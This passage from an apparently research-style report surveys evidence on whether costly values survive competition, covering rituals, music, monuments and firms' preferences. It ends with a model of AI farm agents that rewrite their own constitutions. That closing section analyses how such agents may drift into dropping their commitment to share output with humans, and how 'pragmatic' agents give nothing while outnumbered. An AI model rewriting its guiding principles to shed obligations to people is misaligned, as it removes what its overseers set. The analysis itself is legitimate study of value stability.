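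Even if ritual brings help, it may not survive over generations. Suppose this help allows devout couples to raise 2.4 children on average, while other couples raise 2. If a quarter of the devout couples' children give up the ritual and nobody else takes it up, each devout couple leaves only 1.8 devout children. The number of practitioners then falls by a tenth each generation, although the ritual benefits everyone who performs it. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to follow families for decades and count both how many children they raise and how many of those children keep the practice.

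### Punishment when groups compete

Theories of cultural group selection suggest that competition between groups should make people more willing to enforce useful norms. Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, tested this with 122 Dutch students in groups of six. Each student could keep €2 or contribute it to the group, and could then pay 10 cents to deduct 30 cents from another member's earnings. Some groups played alone, while others competed for a €43.20 bonus, with each group's share depending on how many of its members contributed.

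Students in competing groups spent an average of 39 cents punishing defectors, the members who kept their money, compared with 17 cents in groups that played alone. Competition had no detectable effect on the few cents students spent punishing contributors. Its effect on punishing defectors was modest, and statistically borderline before the researchers adjusted for other influences. The effect came entirely from students in competing groups responding more strongly to how much punishment they expected from others. Students who expected little punishment from the rest of their group had little inclination to punish.

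In Boyd and Richerson's model, people also punish members who fail to punish, but students in the experiment had no chance to do this. The norm was also useful to the group, so students might not have paid to punish someone for skipping a pointless ceremony. No group replaced another. Rebers and Koopmans acknowledge that selection among individuals in small ancestral societies could also have produced the behaviour they observed.

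### How a pilgrimage begins

Around 2014, people began to gather at a ridge in the Peruvian highlands where they saw the face of Christ in the rock. According to the most common story, a miner prayed there on his way to a gold mine and came back rich. Thousands of people now visit every August. In *The emergence of a new pilgrimage as an assurance game*, Restrepo Ochoa and Moya (2025) argue that signalling can't explain how such a practice starts, because climbing a mountain alone doesn't show devotion until people agree that it does.

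They treat joining the pilgrimage as a coordination problem. Suppose staying home is worth 1, and going is worth 2 if at least four people in a group of ten go and 0 otherwise. A person should go only if there is more than an even chance that at least three of the other nine will. If those nine decide independently and each has the same probability of going, that probability must be above about 29 percent. The pilgrimage dies out if the probability starts below this threshold, and everyone eventually joins if it starts above it.

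A new pilgrimage can pass the threshold by luck. In the researchers' simulations, people's ordinary incomes vary at random, and someone who has a good year after visiting the shrine comes to think better of pilgrimage. Others learn from that person's experience. Most runs still end with no one going, but sometimes enough early pilgrims are lucky for attendance to pass the threshold, and the benefits of gathering then sustain it. This happens more often in small groups and where incomes are unpredictable, as they are for miners. It is also more likely if pilgrims talk only about their successes, or if custom holds that a wish is granted only after three visits.

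In this account, the expense of the journey is only an obstacle, whereas in a signalling account it keeps free-riders out. The model assumes that gathering brings real shared benefits, but the pilgrims the researchers interviewed mostly wanted their wishes granted and seldom mentioned meeting new people.

The need to coordinate could also keep pilgrims travelling to an established shrine even if a nearer one could provide the same benefits, because the first people to switch would find nobody else there. The longer journey could then continue for a long time, until enough pilgrims agreed to change together.

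## Evidence on art, music and ornament

People also spend time and effort on songs, carvings and fine clothes, and these resemble the composer's unsold music more closely than a pilgrimage does. Researchers have proposed that such display attracts mates, bonds groups, conveys information to rivals and infants, is a by-product of other abilities, suits the human mind, or protects populations from famine. These explanations differ on when display should disappear.

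### Mate choice and the runaway process

Male long-tailed widowbirds in Kenya grow tails about half a metre long. In 1982 the biologist Malte Andersson cut some males' tails short and glued the pieces onto other males' tails. The males with lengthened tails attracted the most new nesting females, so females evidently preferred longer tails.

The standard explanation, which Turchin, in *Not a Feather Shy of Magnificent*, applies to birds of paradise, is that such ornaments are costly signals of health, like the peacock's tail. The geneticist Ronald Fisher proposed another explanation in the early twentieth century, in which the ornament need not reveal anything:

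1. Some females come to prefer longer tails, perhaps because slightly longer tails once helped males fly.
2. These females mate with long-tailed males. Their offspring tend to inherit both the tail, which only sons grow, and the preference, which only daughters act on.
3. The sons attract more mates than other males do. They also carry their mothers' preference, so their success spreads it.
4. As more females become choosy, even longer tails bring more mates. This continues until long tails kill so many males that the extra mates no longer make up for it.

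Suppose a long tail cuts a male's chance of surviving to breed by a fifth. One female in five accepts only long-tailed males, the rest mate at random, and half of the surviving males have long tails. A surviving long-tailed male then averages 1.2 mates and a short-tailed one 0.8. After allowing for the extra deaths, long-tailed males still leave 20 percent more offspring. If more than one female in five is choosy, long tails eventually spread to all males.

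Gerald Wilkinson and Paul Reillo tested the link between ornament and preference in stalk-eyed flies, whose eyes sit at the ends of long stalks. For 13 generations, they selected breeding males by stalk length. Females from the short-stalked lines came to prefer short-stalked males, although nobody had selected females for preference. This supports the second step, but it doesn't show how many ornaments in nature arose this way, because a preference for healthy males could also become linked to an ornament.

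Darwin thought human music began as courtship. In *Origins of music in credible signaling*, Mehr, Krasnow and colleagues (2021) argue that music lacks the usual marks of a courtship display. Musical ability doesn't emerge at puberty, and people sing while working, healing and mourning. Men and women also perceive music about equally well. A large twin study found only weak and inconsistent links between musical ability and reproductive success, no stronger in men than in women. Human clothing also doesn't fit well with the pattern in many birds, where males are more colourful than females. Turchin found in a nineteenth-century history of costume that men seldom dressed more colourfully than women.

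Fashions could still keep escalating without genetic inheritance. In reply to a reader, Turchin suggests that fashions will probably become more and more expensive if people copy the clothes of those with higher status and those at the top keep buying something new to stand apart. Another reader objects that the rich also copy cheap clothes, such as jeans.

A runaway display can survive fierce competition, but only while choosers share the preference for it. If the choosy females in the example lost interest and sons inherited their fathers' tails, the share of long-tailed males would fall from 90 percent to about half in ten generations. AI agents could in principle keep each other composing if they picked partners by their music and passed on both the music and the taste for it. But a client who stops caring about a trader's music loses nothing, whereas a female bird who ignores the common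 preference may have sons who attract few mates.

### Music that bonds groups

Other primates maintain friendships mainly by grooming each other, which takes too long in large groups. In *Music as a coevolved system for social bonding* (2020), Savage, Loui and colleagues argue that singing and dancing let our ancestors bond with many people at once. On their account, people first invented simple forms of music, and the benefits then favoured genes for musical ability, much as dairy farming favoured genes for digesting milk.

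Their evidence includes the form of music. A steady beat helps people move together, fixed pitches help voices match, and repetition makes a song easier to join. Soloists need these features much less. Men's and women's voices also differ by roughly an octave, which lets them sing the same tune together, while chimpanzees have no such difference between the sexes.

Experiments suggest that making music together can change how people feel about each other. Adults in singing classes grew close faster than adults in other classes, and people who moved in time with others tended to cooperate more afterwards. Dancing in time also made people less sensitive to pain, but not after they took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids, which suggests that these opioids contribute to the effect.

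Mehr and colleagues reply that participants may have behaved as they thought the researchers expected. Savage and colleagues cite a virtual-reality experiment that still found an effect after ruling out several such explanations. But they acknowledge that reviews of the experiments don't settle whether music adds anything beyond other coordinated activity. If it doesn't, a group could get the same bond from an activity that also produces something useful.

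Mehr and colleagues argue that even if music bonds people, it need not have evolved to do so, just as rain makes corn grow but doesn't fall for that purpose. They also raise the free-rider problem: someone unmoved by singing could enjoy their neighbours' generosity without returning it, and so have more resources for their own children. They add that talking coordinates people with less effort than singing, which is why a coxswain shouts to the rowers instead of singing. Savage and colleagues reply that conversation is hard to keep up in a large group, while people can dance together all night.

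Fritz argues in the commentary *Is the MSB hypothesis (music as a coevolved system for social bonding)* that the theory is too vague to test, since it doesn't predict, for instance, whether dancing alone at a rock concert should bond people more or less than ballroom dancing. Fritz adds that professional musicians may practise alone for 50 to 100 times as long as they perform in a group. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it sounds, because much of the practice is for performances, and for most of human history people could hear music only by making it or being near someone who did.

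If the bonding theory is right, conflict between groups should encourage music, unless something else bonds people equally well with less effort. Musical bonding among AI agents would need a different mechanism, because the one Savage and colleagues describe relies on human brain chemistry. Without one, an agent could sing in perfect time with others and treat them no better afterwards.

### Music as evidence for rivals and infants

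Mehr and colleagues think music began as a way to give credible information to listeners whose interests partly conflict with the performer's. They propose two origins, territorial calls and calls between parents and infants.

Performing in tight coordination takes practice, so a group that does it well has probably worked together for a long time. Rivals might therefore avoid such a group, and others might want it as an ally. Similarly, magpie-lark pairs that have been together longer are more likely to sing well-coordinated duets, and resident males sing more in response to recordings of such duets than to recordings of poorly coordinated ones. The human evidence is less clear. Listeners rated groups of musicians as better coalitions when the instruments played in time than when they were consistently out of time, but not reliably better than when researchers had scrambled the timing.

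A baby needs attention but can't easily tell whether it has any, since a parent may be looking at it while thinking about something else. Singing is better evidence of attention, because a parent who is singing can't also chat to another adult, and can adjust the song as the baby reacts. Consistent with this, people everywhere sing to babies, and listeners can recognise such songs from cultures they don't know.

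Other commentaries find gaps in both accounts. Killin, Brusse and colleagues, in *Not by signalling alone*, doubt that good timing is strong evidence of how cooperative a group is, and ask whether the benefits to individuals would have outweighed the effort of learning music. They also point out that if early human mothers had children further apart than modern foragers do, fewer infants would have competed for attention at once. Sievers and Wheatley, in *Rapid dissonant grunting*, note that a parent could show attention by grunting rapidly. They suggest that lullabies are gentle because gentle sounds also show that the singer is calm.

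If the signalling account is right, sharper conflict should make music more elaborate, because performers try to impress listeners who become harder to convince. But if listeners can audit the performers with little effort, the display loses its purpose, as the trader's music would.

### By-products of other abilities

The psychologist Steven Pinker suggested in 1997 that music is "auditory cheesecake". People invented cheesecake by combining fat and sugar, which they had evolved to like. Similarly, music may please us because it stimulates abilities that evolved for language, hearing and movement.

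Mehr and colleagues offer six kinds of evidence against this view. Song-like calls evolved separately in many animals, every society has music, its structure is complex, and infants respond to it early. Some brain regions seem to specialise in it, and flutes date back at least 40,000 years. But Leivada points out in *The origins of music in (musi)language* that language is also universal, complex, early to develop and ancient, so these facts are compatible with music being a by-product of language. Many tone-deaf people also have some difficulty with language.

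Harrison and Seale (2021), in *Against unitary theories of music evolution*, accept that bonding and signalling probably shaped musical ability, but think both theories dismiss by-products too quickly. *Making music* (2021) goes further and argues that researchers should assume music is a by-product until they have very strong evidence otherwise. Pinker adds in his commentary that the signalling theory gives no role to the most obvious fact about music, that people enjoy it.

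A by-product lasts only while removing it would sacrifice too much of the useful trait. Suppose a keen ear for speech gives its owner a benefit of 10, and the love of music that comes with it reduces that benefit by 2. If losing the love of music means losing the ear, the love of music stays. But a variant that lost the love of music and only a tenth of the ear's value would have a net benefit of 9 instead of 8, so it would spread.

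People with specific musical anhedonia get no pleasure from music, though they hear it normally and enjoy other things. The condition is fairly rare, perhaps because loving music puts humans at very little disadvantage, because it brings some benefit, or because few mutations remove it without also affecting hearing or other pleasures.

A by-product doesn't need an audience, so replacing human listeners with machines wouldn't be enough to remove it. Stronger competition would give developers more reason to look for a way to remove the by-product while keeping the abilities that produce it. They can alter an AI model and test the result in days, although training a model to lose one trait may also change others.

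### Forms that suit the mind

In cultural attraction, a form becomes common because people who learn or repeat it tend to change it in the same direction, whether or not it benefits anyone. The anthropologist Dan Sperber explained this using Little Red Riding Hood. Someone who heard the story without its happy ending might well add one when retelling it.

Lumaca, Brattico and Baggio, in *Signaling games and music as a credible signal*, describe experiments that produced this effect in the laboratory. One participant used short sequences of tones to convey emotions to another, who then passed the code on to a third, and so on. As small mistakes accumulated, each chain of participants developed its own style, but the melodies and rhythms came to resemble patterns found in real music. How quickly a participant's brain reacted to unexpected sounds predicted how much structure that person added.

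Artistic forms can also adapt to their surroundings. *Ecological and psychological factors in the cultural evolution of music* (Scott-Phillips, Tominaga and Miton) cites research on old Italian violins. Andrea Amati's sixteenth-century violins sounded more like male singers, while those of Antonio Stradivari, who worked after female voices had become popular, sounded more like women.

Attraction can keep a practice common even when it puts its practitioners at a disadvantage. In a hypothetical community, a tenth of the apprentices who learn from potters who decorate their pots leave the decoration off, while 60 percent of those who learn from other potters add it because they like patterns. The share of potters who decorate settles at 86 percent. If decorating takes so much time that these potters train 10 percent fewer apprentices, the share falls only to 85 percent, because apprentices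 of potters who don't decorate keep adding decoration themselves. If apprentices always copied their teachers, the same handicap would eventually eliminate decoration.

This protection covers any form that suits the learners, so a stamped pattern may replace a painted one if it pleases them as much. It is also weaker when copying is exact, as it often is with software, because a copy of an agent that trades but doesn't compose has no chance to reinvent composing. Where AI agents learn by imitating each other, their own biases would determine which forms return. Models trained on human writing might restore the happy ending, for example.

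### Monuments as insurance

The archaeologist Robert Dunnell proposed in 1989 that "waste", such as effort spent on monuments, could help populations survive in unpredictable environments, an idea he revisited in *The Concept of Waste in an Evolutionary Archaeology* (1999). People who build monuments in good years have less time and food for raising children, so there are fewer people to feed when the harvest fails. In a bad year they can also stop building and look for food.

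Madsen, Lipo and Cannon's *Reproductive Tradeoffs In Uncertain Environments* turned the idea into a formal model, using theories of selection in changing environments. Its central point is that population growth multiplies from year to year, so a disaster can outweigh several good harvests. In the following example, two populations start with 100 people each. The last column shows what would happen if each population grew at its average rate every year.

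| Population | Good year | Bad year | After 10 good and 10 bad years | After 20 average years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | Grows 25% | Shrinks 15% | 183 | 265 |
| Non-builders | Grows 60% | Shrinks 40% | 66 | 673 |

The builders grow more slowly on average, 5 percent a year against 10, but do far better when conditions swing widely.

Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo applied this reasoning to Rapa Nui (Easter Island), where people carved nearly a thousand stone statues despite poor soil and uncertain rainfall. According to the course notes *Hunt and Lipo present another view*, they expect more elaborate display wherever productivity varies greatly and unpredictably. Rapa Nui is consistent with that prediction, but also with other explanations. In 2019 Robert DiNapoli and colleagues, including Hunt and Lipo, reported that the islanders tended to put their statue platforms near fresh water,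 which would make sense if communities used the statues to show they controlled the water.

Carleton, McCauley and Collard (2019) tested the idea with simulated populations in *Agent-based model experiments cast doubt on Dunnell's adaptive waste explanation* and, as the title indicates, found evidence against it. The incentives are also a problem, because if a community shares food in bad years, a family that skips the building work can raise more children in good years and still eat when the harvest fails. Finally, the benefit comes from smaller families and spare labour, neither of which requires a statue. A custom of marrying late could slow population growth, and a full granary would be more useful in a famine.

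If Dunnell is right, larger swings between good and bad years should favour waste, and intense competition in steady conditions should remove it. A monument would protect its builders even if nobody looked at it. A trading agent that spent its surplus on music in good years might likewise avoid expanding too far before a crash, but a rival that kept the same surplus as a cash reserve would still have the money when the crash came.

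## Evidence from firms and their owners

Business is a good place to look for the effects of competition on costly preferences, because firms keep accounts and a firm that loses money for long enough has to close.

The market-selection hypothesis holds that competition leaves only firms that behave as if they were maximising profit. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued for a weaker version, in which firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever their owners were trying to do. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might mistake their luck for foresight. Milton Friedman went further in 1953 and argued that natural selection among firms helps to justify the assumption that they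 maximise profit.

Alchian's version leaves more room for costly values, because a firm only has to beat its actual competitors. If every brewery in a town gives a tenth of its profits to the church, the custom is safe until a brewery opens that keeps all its profits. Luck can also keep a firm going. In an example Alchian borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel, a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the two players are level again. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand. So a firm that has kept an expensive tradition for a century may have been lucky.

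Friedman's version also has a problem with risk. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) shows that an owner who maximises the expected value of her dividends, counting later ones for less, is sure to go bankrupt eventually. She takes out any cash above a certain level, so a long enough run of losses will use up what remains. An owner who keeps more cash in the firm than would maximise the value of her dividends can last longer. Blume and Easley (2002) added that prices shift as firms grow, changing which firms are most profitable, and that inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones.

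### How spending costs an owner wealth

A firm can survive while its owner falls behind other owners. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied which investors keep their wealth in the long run. They proved that if people can trade claims on every possible event, only the accuracy of their beliefs and their patience matter, where patience is how much weight they give to future consumption compared with consumption now.

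So if two owners hold identical investments but one spends an extra 1 percent of his wealth on an orchestra every year, his share of their combined wealth shrinks as the composer's did.

Patience can even make up for bad judgement. Suppose investors bet every year on one of two equally likely outcomes. In a simple version of the model, each investor keeps a fraction *β* of her wealth invested and divides it between the outcomes according to her beliefs. If she gives the first outcome a probability of *q*, her long-run success depends on

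ln *β* − ½ ln(½ / *q*) − ½ ln(½ / (1 − *q*)).

The investor with the highest value eventually owns nearly everything. An investor who judges the odds correctly but spends 5 percent of her wealth a year has a value of −0.051. Another who wrongly thinks the odds are 60 to 40 but spends only 2 percent a year has a value of −0.041, so his wealth grows about 1 percent a year faster than hers.

A costly value puts an owner at a disadvantage only if it raises his total spending or worsens his investments. An owner who spends on an orchestra what others spend on yachts keeps pace with them. Since all human owners spend something on themselves, a music lover with otherwise modest tastes can keep up with most of them, though not with an owner who consumes nothing.

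These results depend on people being able to trade claims on everything. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes what can go wrong when they can't. Optimists may push up the price of an asset so far that a sensible investor spends more now and saves less. She then loses her share of wealth to people with less accurate beliefs.

### Becker's argument about prejudice

In 1957 the economist Gary Becker described racial prejudice as a taste that employers pay to indulge. An employer who gives up profit to avoid black workers, simply out of dislike, has a costly value in this report's sense. The example is ugly, but researchers have tested it far more thoroughly than they have tested a love of music.

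Suppose an hour's work produces goods worth $25 whoever does it, and white workers earn $20 an hour while black workers earn $16. An employer who hires only white workers makes $5 an hour on each of them. One who hires black workers makes $9 an hour on each and can use the extra $4 to expand. As more employers hire black workers, they bid up those workers' wages until the gap closes. Kenneth Arrow concluded in 1973 that if any firms didn't discriminate at all, only those firms would survive. Becker expected competition to stop people's feelings from affecting wages, but he didn't expect it to change those feelings.

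For much of the twentieth century, US states kept out banks from other states and limited how many branches a bank could open. They lifted these restrictions at different times, mostly between the mid-1970s and 1994, so researchers can test the effects of competition by comparing states that had already opened their markets with states that hadn't.

The most direct effects were on the banks themselves. In *The Division of Spoils* (2001), Black and Strahan found that after deregulation men's wages in banking fell by about 12 percent and women's by only 3 percent. Banks that faced little competition had apparently shared their extra profits mostly with men. In *Competition and Discrimination* (1999), Sandra Black describes a similar test using imports. If foreign competition makes discrimination harder to afford, it should help women most in industries that a few firms used to dominate, since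 firms with many competitors could already afford little discrimination. Black and Elizabeth Brainerd later found that global competition had narrowed the gap between men's and women's pay in manufacturing.

Bank deregulation also made it easier for new firms of all kinds to borrow. Levine, Rubinstein and Levkov (2014), in *Bank Deregulation and Racial Inequality in America*, used deregulation to study the wages of black and white men across the whole economy. They estimated prejudice in each state by comparing the number of interracial marriages in the 1970 census with the number they would expect given the state's population. In the more prejudiced half of the states, deregulation removed, within five years, about a third of the racial wage gap that education, experience and similar characteristics don't explain.

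In the less prejudiced states, new firms also multiplied, but black workers' relative wages didn't rise. Becker's theory predicts this, and a general economic boom would not easily explain it. Levine and colleagues also found that black workers gained relative to white workers in the same industry and occupation, so the gains didn't come only from moves to better-paid kinds of job. Still, two-thirds of the wage gap remained after five years.

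### Whether prejudiced firms close

Wages may change because prejudiced employers go out of business or because they start to behave differently. Pager (2016), in *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*, followed up an experiment in which black, white and Latino men with equivalent, fictitious résumés had applied for the same jobs in New York in 2004. She traced 139 of the employers. By 2010, after the financial crisis, 36 percent of those that had discriminated against the black applicant had closed, compared with 17 percent of the rest.

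Roughly 12 of the 33 employers that seemed to discriminate closed, compared with 18 of the other 106, so a few businesses could change the result considerably. Pager also tested each employer only once, and some that seemed to discriminate may have turned down the black applicant for an unrelated reason. The difference persisted when she adjusted for size, assets and industry. But she notes that an employer who hires by gut feeling may also invest that way, in which case the discrimination was only a symptom of the bad management that closed the business.

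Evidence from Austria suggests that competition both drives out firms that avoid hiring women and leads surviving firms to hire more of them. Weber and Zulehner (2009), in *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, compared new firms by their share of women employees relative to others in their industry. Firms that started with the smallest shares closed about 18 months earlier than firms with a typical share, and those that survived hired more women over time. Firms with unusually many women lasted no longer than typical firms. This fits the theory, in which avoiding women is costly but hiring more of them than usual brings no further advantage.

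An owner can therefore stop acting on a costly preference while still holding it. If conditions later become easier, he may act on it again, which he couldn't do if he had gone bankrupt.

### What competition does to behaviour

People may also behave worse under competition even when it drives no one out of business. In a well-known experiment, participants were more willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. Later experiments with other designs gave mixed results, so Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked many research teams to design their own tests and ran 45 of them on a total of 18,123 people.

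In one experiment, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores. In the competitive version, they earned a bonus for reporting a higher score than a rival, so honesty could cost them money. In another experiment, participants competed at a tedious task for a £10 prize and then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity. Giving cost the same with or without competition, so any change in giving would come from the participants' attitudes.

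On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.09 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the non-competitive condition would behave better than one from the competitive condition about 52 times out of 100. The true effect varied between designs, with a standard deviation of about 0.17. If these figures are taken at face value, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. Huber and colleagues found no clear effect in the half of the designs that the other teams had rated most highly. The experiments took place online among strangers and nobody went out of business, so they provide little evidence about what decades of competition would do.

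Competition between firms may also encourage cooperation within them, as theories of cultural group selection predict. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018) tested this in *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality* by comparing trust among workers in different industries. In an American survey of 614 workers, those in more competitive industries were more likely to agree that most people can be trusted. German workers who changed industries became more trusting, on average, when they moved to a more competitive one and less trusting when they moved to a less competitive one.

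The researchers also used the same bank deregulation that Levine and his co-authors studied. Trust hardly changed for three years after a state admitted outside banks, and then began to rise. They estimate that the share of trusting people rose by 1.6 percentage points a year relative to the state's earlier trend. Over ten years that would be 16 points, an increase so large that the exact figure probably depends on how well they estimated the trend.

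They then ran an experiment in Paris to find out why. Pairs of strangers each received €10 a round and chose how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally between the two. A player who put in €1 got back 75 cents of it. By the last of 19 rounds, the typical player contributed less than €1. Other pairs received their pot only if they had put in at least as much as a rival pair, and the typical player in these pairs contributed more than €6 for most of the game. Afterwards, 67 percent of the players in competing pairs said people could be trusted, compared with 51 percent of the others.

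Seeing rivals contribute raised a player's trust as much as seeing a partner contribute, even though generous rivals made the player poorer. Francois and colleagues conclude that players were learning what other people are like. But competition had also changed the incentives. If everyone else puts in €10, a player who puts in €9 loses the whole pot, so contributing is the selfish choice too. The experiment shows that competition can support profitable cooperation, but it doesn't test a value that brings the group nothing.

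### Why some costly preferences last

A costly preference can last in business because the firm has market power, because customers or workers pay for it, or because the firm's legal structure protects it.

A firm has market power if it can charge well above its costs without losing its customers. Suppose a town's only bank could make $20 million a year but makes $17 million because its owner refuses to employ women. Market power lets the bank survive despite his preference, but he has $3 million less a year to spend or invest, so his wealth grows more slowly than it could. The bank would also be worth more to a buyer without the prejudice, who might offer to buy it. Pager describes a study of American factories by Judith Hellerstein, David Neumark and Kenneth Troske that is consistent with this. Factories that employed more women were more profitable, especially among factories with market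 power. But over five years, the factories with fewer women didn't grow more slowly or change owners more often.

Customers may cover the cost instead. In a field experiment in 26 American grocery stores, Jens Hainmueller and colleagues found that a Fair Trade label raised sales of two popular coffees by almost 10 percent. Workers can also cover the cost by accepting lower wages from an employer whose aims they share. The preference is then no longer a net cost to the firm, so the firm faces no competitive pressure to drop it. The customers and workers end up with less wealth unless they cut back on something else. Customers' prejudice can be profitable in the same way. If diners pay more at a restaurant that employs only white waiters, the owner will profit from discriminating, even if he would rather not.

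### Companies that foundations own

The strongest legal protection comes from industrial foundations, non-profit bodies common in northern Europe that own businesses and have no owners themselves. The Carlsberg Foundation, which a Danish brewer set up in 1876 to support science, still controls the Carlsberg brewery. A related foundation has used money from the brewery to buy art for Danish museums since 1902.

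Economists have reasons to expect foundation-owned companies to do badly. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms* (2023) points out that board members who don't profit personally may monitor managers less closely. A foundation that wants to keep control may also be unable to raise money by selling shares, which would slow the company's growth. But an owner that never has to sell can wait longer for research to pay off.

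Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, found that Danish foundation-owned companies survived longer and changed owners less often than other companies. These companies also replaced their managers less often and borrowed less. Low debt could explain much of the longer survival, as in Dutta and Radner's model, where an owner who leaves more money in the firm lasts longer. Founders also seldom give a failing company to a foundation, so many of these companies were probably strong to begin with. Nine industrial foundations helped to pay for the research, as Thomsen and colleagues disclosed in a 2019 correction.

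IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* summarises a comparison across 28 countries. Foundation-owned firms scored about 8 points higher than other firms on environmental, social and governance ratings, and remained financially competitive. Firms earn higher ratings partly for what they disclose, so the ratings are an imperfect measure of how much a firm gives up for its aims.

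Giving money away need not weaken the company. Suppose two breweries each earn €100 million and reinvest €70 million. One gives its remaining €30 million to a museum, while its rival pays the same amount to shareholders. Both grow equally fast. The brewery that funds the museum falls behind only if the rival's shareholders reinvest their dividends in brewing, or accept smaller ones so that their company can expand. A foundation that owns a company is thus mainly giving away money that ordinary shareholders would have spent on themselves.

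The public benefit corporation, a legal form that several AI companies have chosen, offers weaker protection. Its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and a majority of them can vote to turn the company back into an ordinary one. In 2020 the shareholders of the French food company Danone adopted a similar form almost unanimously. Less than a year later, after investors had complained about the company's performance, the board removed the chief executive who had championed the change, although Danone kept its new legal status.

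A foundation's charter is harder to change, so it protects bad aims as firmly as good ones. A founder could use one to keep shareholders from interfering whether he wanted his company to fund museums forever or never to employ Catholics. Anti-discrimination law might block the second aim, but competition would do little to stop it as long as the company made a profit.

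## A simulated economy in which AI agents share output with humans

A foundation's charter lasts partly because few people can change it, but some AI agents rewrite the instructions that serve as their charter. Agents with less generous instructions may outgrow the rest. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) uses a mathematical model and a simulation to examine whether a population of agents that rewrite their instructions would keep giving part of its output to humans. In the simulation, a language model runs every farm in a small economy.

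### The farming game

Half of the farms grow barley and half grow hops. Each round, every barley farm meets a random hop farm, and if both agree to trade, they combine their crops into beer. If either refuses, both get nothing. Each farm then divides its beer between humans, who drink it, and expansion. Some farms close every round, and the more a farm has invested in expansion, the better its chance of winning the new farms that replace them. A new farm inherits the constitution (a written list of principles) of the farm that won it.

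In the mathematical model, every completed trade yields one unit, so a farm that gives away a share *s* has a fitness of (1 − *s*) times its chance of completing a trade. A farm that puts weight *α* on humans relative to its own expansion gives away a share *s* = *α*/(1 + *α*), so a farm with a weight of 1 gives away half its beer.

Giving beer away is a costly value, like the composer's music. A farm that gives half away grows half as fast as a selfish farm that completes as many trades. But unlike the composer, who could trade with anyone, a farm needs a willing partner, and generous farms can refuse to trade with selfish ones.

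### Rules that enforce other rules

Refusing to trade with selfish farms has the same weakness as punishing people who skip a ritual, because nobody objects to a farm that gives but trades with anyone. Such farms can become common by drift, and selfish farms will then find plenty of partners and spread. Adding a rule against trading with these lenient farms doesn't solve the problem, because nobody enforces the new rule.

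Chassang proves that every finite chain of such rules has this weakness. A farm that drops the highest rule in use loses no partners and may gain some, so the population has no tendency to restore the rule. Dropping a rule usually brings no definite advantage, so a large population could take a long time to lose them all. But an entirely selfish population is evolutionarily stable, because a few generous farms in it grow more slowly than their neighbours, and a few farms that refuse selfish partners have almost nobody to trade with.

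The solution is a self-enforcing rule under which norm enforcers refuse to trade with any farm whose constitution is weaker than their own in any respect, including this rule. If a small share *ε* of farms drop any part of the norm, the remaining enforcers trade with each other and have a fitness of (1 − *s*)(1 − *ε*). The deviators can trade only among themselves, so their fitness is at most *ε*. They die out as long as *ε* is below (1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*), which is one third if farms give half their beer and 47 percent if they give a tenth.

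This resembles the earlier models in which people punish those who fail to punish, or discriminate against newcomers whose preferences they can see. As in those models, the content of the norm makes no difference.

### What repeated mutation does

A norm that resists one small invasion may still fail the harder test of stochastic stability, because a disadvantaged rival can take over a finite population by luck. Molina and Earn (2021) show in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* that, in general, no population is large enough to ignore this possibility.

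Chassang therefore considers *N* farms that are all either selfish or norm enforcers. The economy replaces one farm at a time, and farms occasionally switch type, with both kinds of switch equally likely. If switches are very rare, the population is nearly always all one type, and its long-run behaviour depends on which type is easier to displace. The chance that a single selfish farm takes over from the enforcers is (2 − *s*)^−(*N*−1). The chance that a single enforcer takes over from selfish farms is [(1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*)]^(*N*−1). The second chance divided by the first is (1 − *s*)^(*N*−1), so the long-run share of enforcers is

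(1 − *s*)^(*N*−1) / [1 + (1 − *s*)^(*N*−1)].

If enforcers gave nothing away, each type would prevail half the time. Giving away a fraction *s* multiplies the enforcers' odds by 1 − *s* at each of the *N* − 1 possible mixed populations. With ten farms and a tenth given away, their odds are 0.9^9, or about 0.387 to 1, so they prevail 0.387/1.387, or 28 percent, of the time. With a hundred farms, they almost never prevail.

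| Share of beer given | Enforcers repel invasions smaller than | Long-run share, 10 farms | Long-run share, 100 farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.7% | 48% | 27% |
| 10% | 47.4% | 28% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 0.2% | practically nil |

However, the farms may never reach their long-run pattern. A single selfish farm takes over about once in 320 attempts when there are ten farms that give a tenth, and about once in 4 × 10^27 when there are a hundred. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2009), in *Strategy abundance in 2 × 2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, warn that a population with rare mutations can take very long to show its long-run pattern in games like this one. Chassang suggests that his formula may describe the medium run, but that seems doubtful for large populations unless mutations are frequent or change many farms at once.

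He also considers equal switching rates optimistic, because there are more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it. Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues (2006), in *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation*, provide a more general formula that allows for unequal rates. If farms lose the norm ten times as often as they regain it, the 1 in the denominator becomes 10, and the share for ten farms falls from 28 percent to below 4 percent. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, studied two well-known models, one of them about costly punishment, and found that cooperation declined when they replaced equally likely mutations with other reasonable patterns.

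### Giving only when the norm is secure

Chassang proposes pragmatic norm enforcers, farms that enforce the norm but relax it when they are outnumbered. In one of his numerical examples, they behave like selfish farms when they make up less than half of the population, trading with anyone and giving nothing. Between 50 and 85 percent, they trade only with each other but still give nothing. Above 85 percent, their gifts rise gradually, reaching half their beer at 95 percent.

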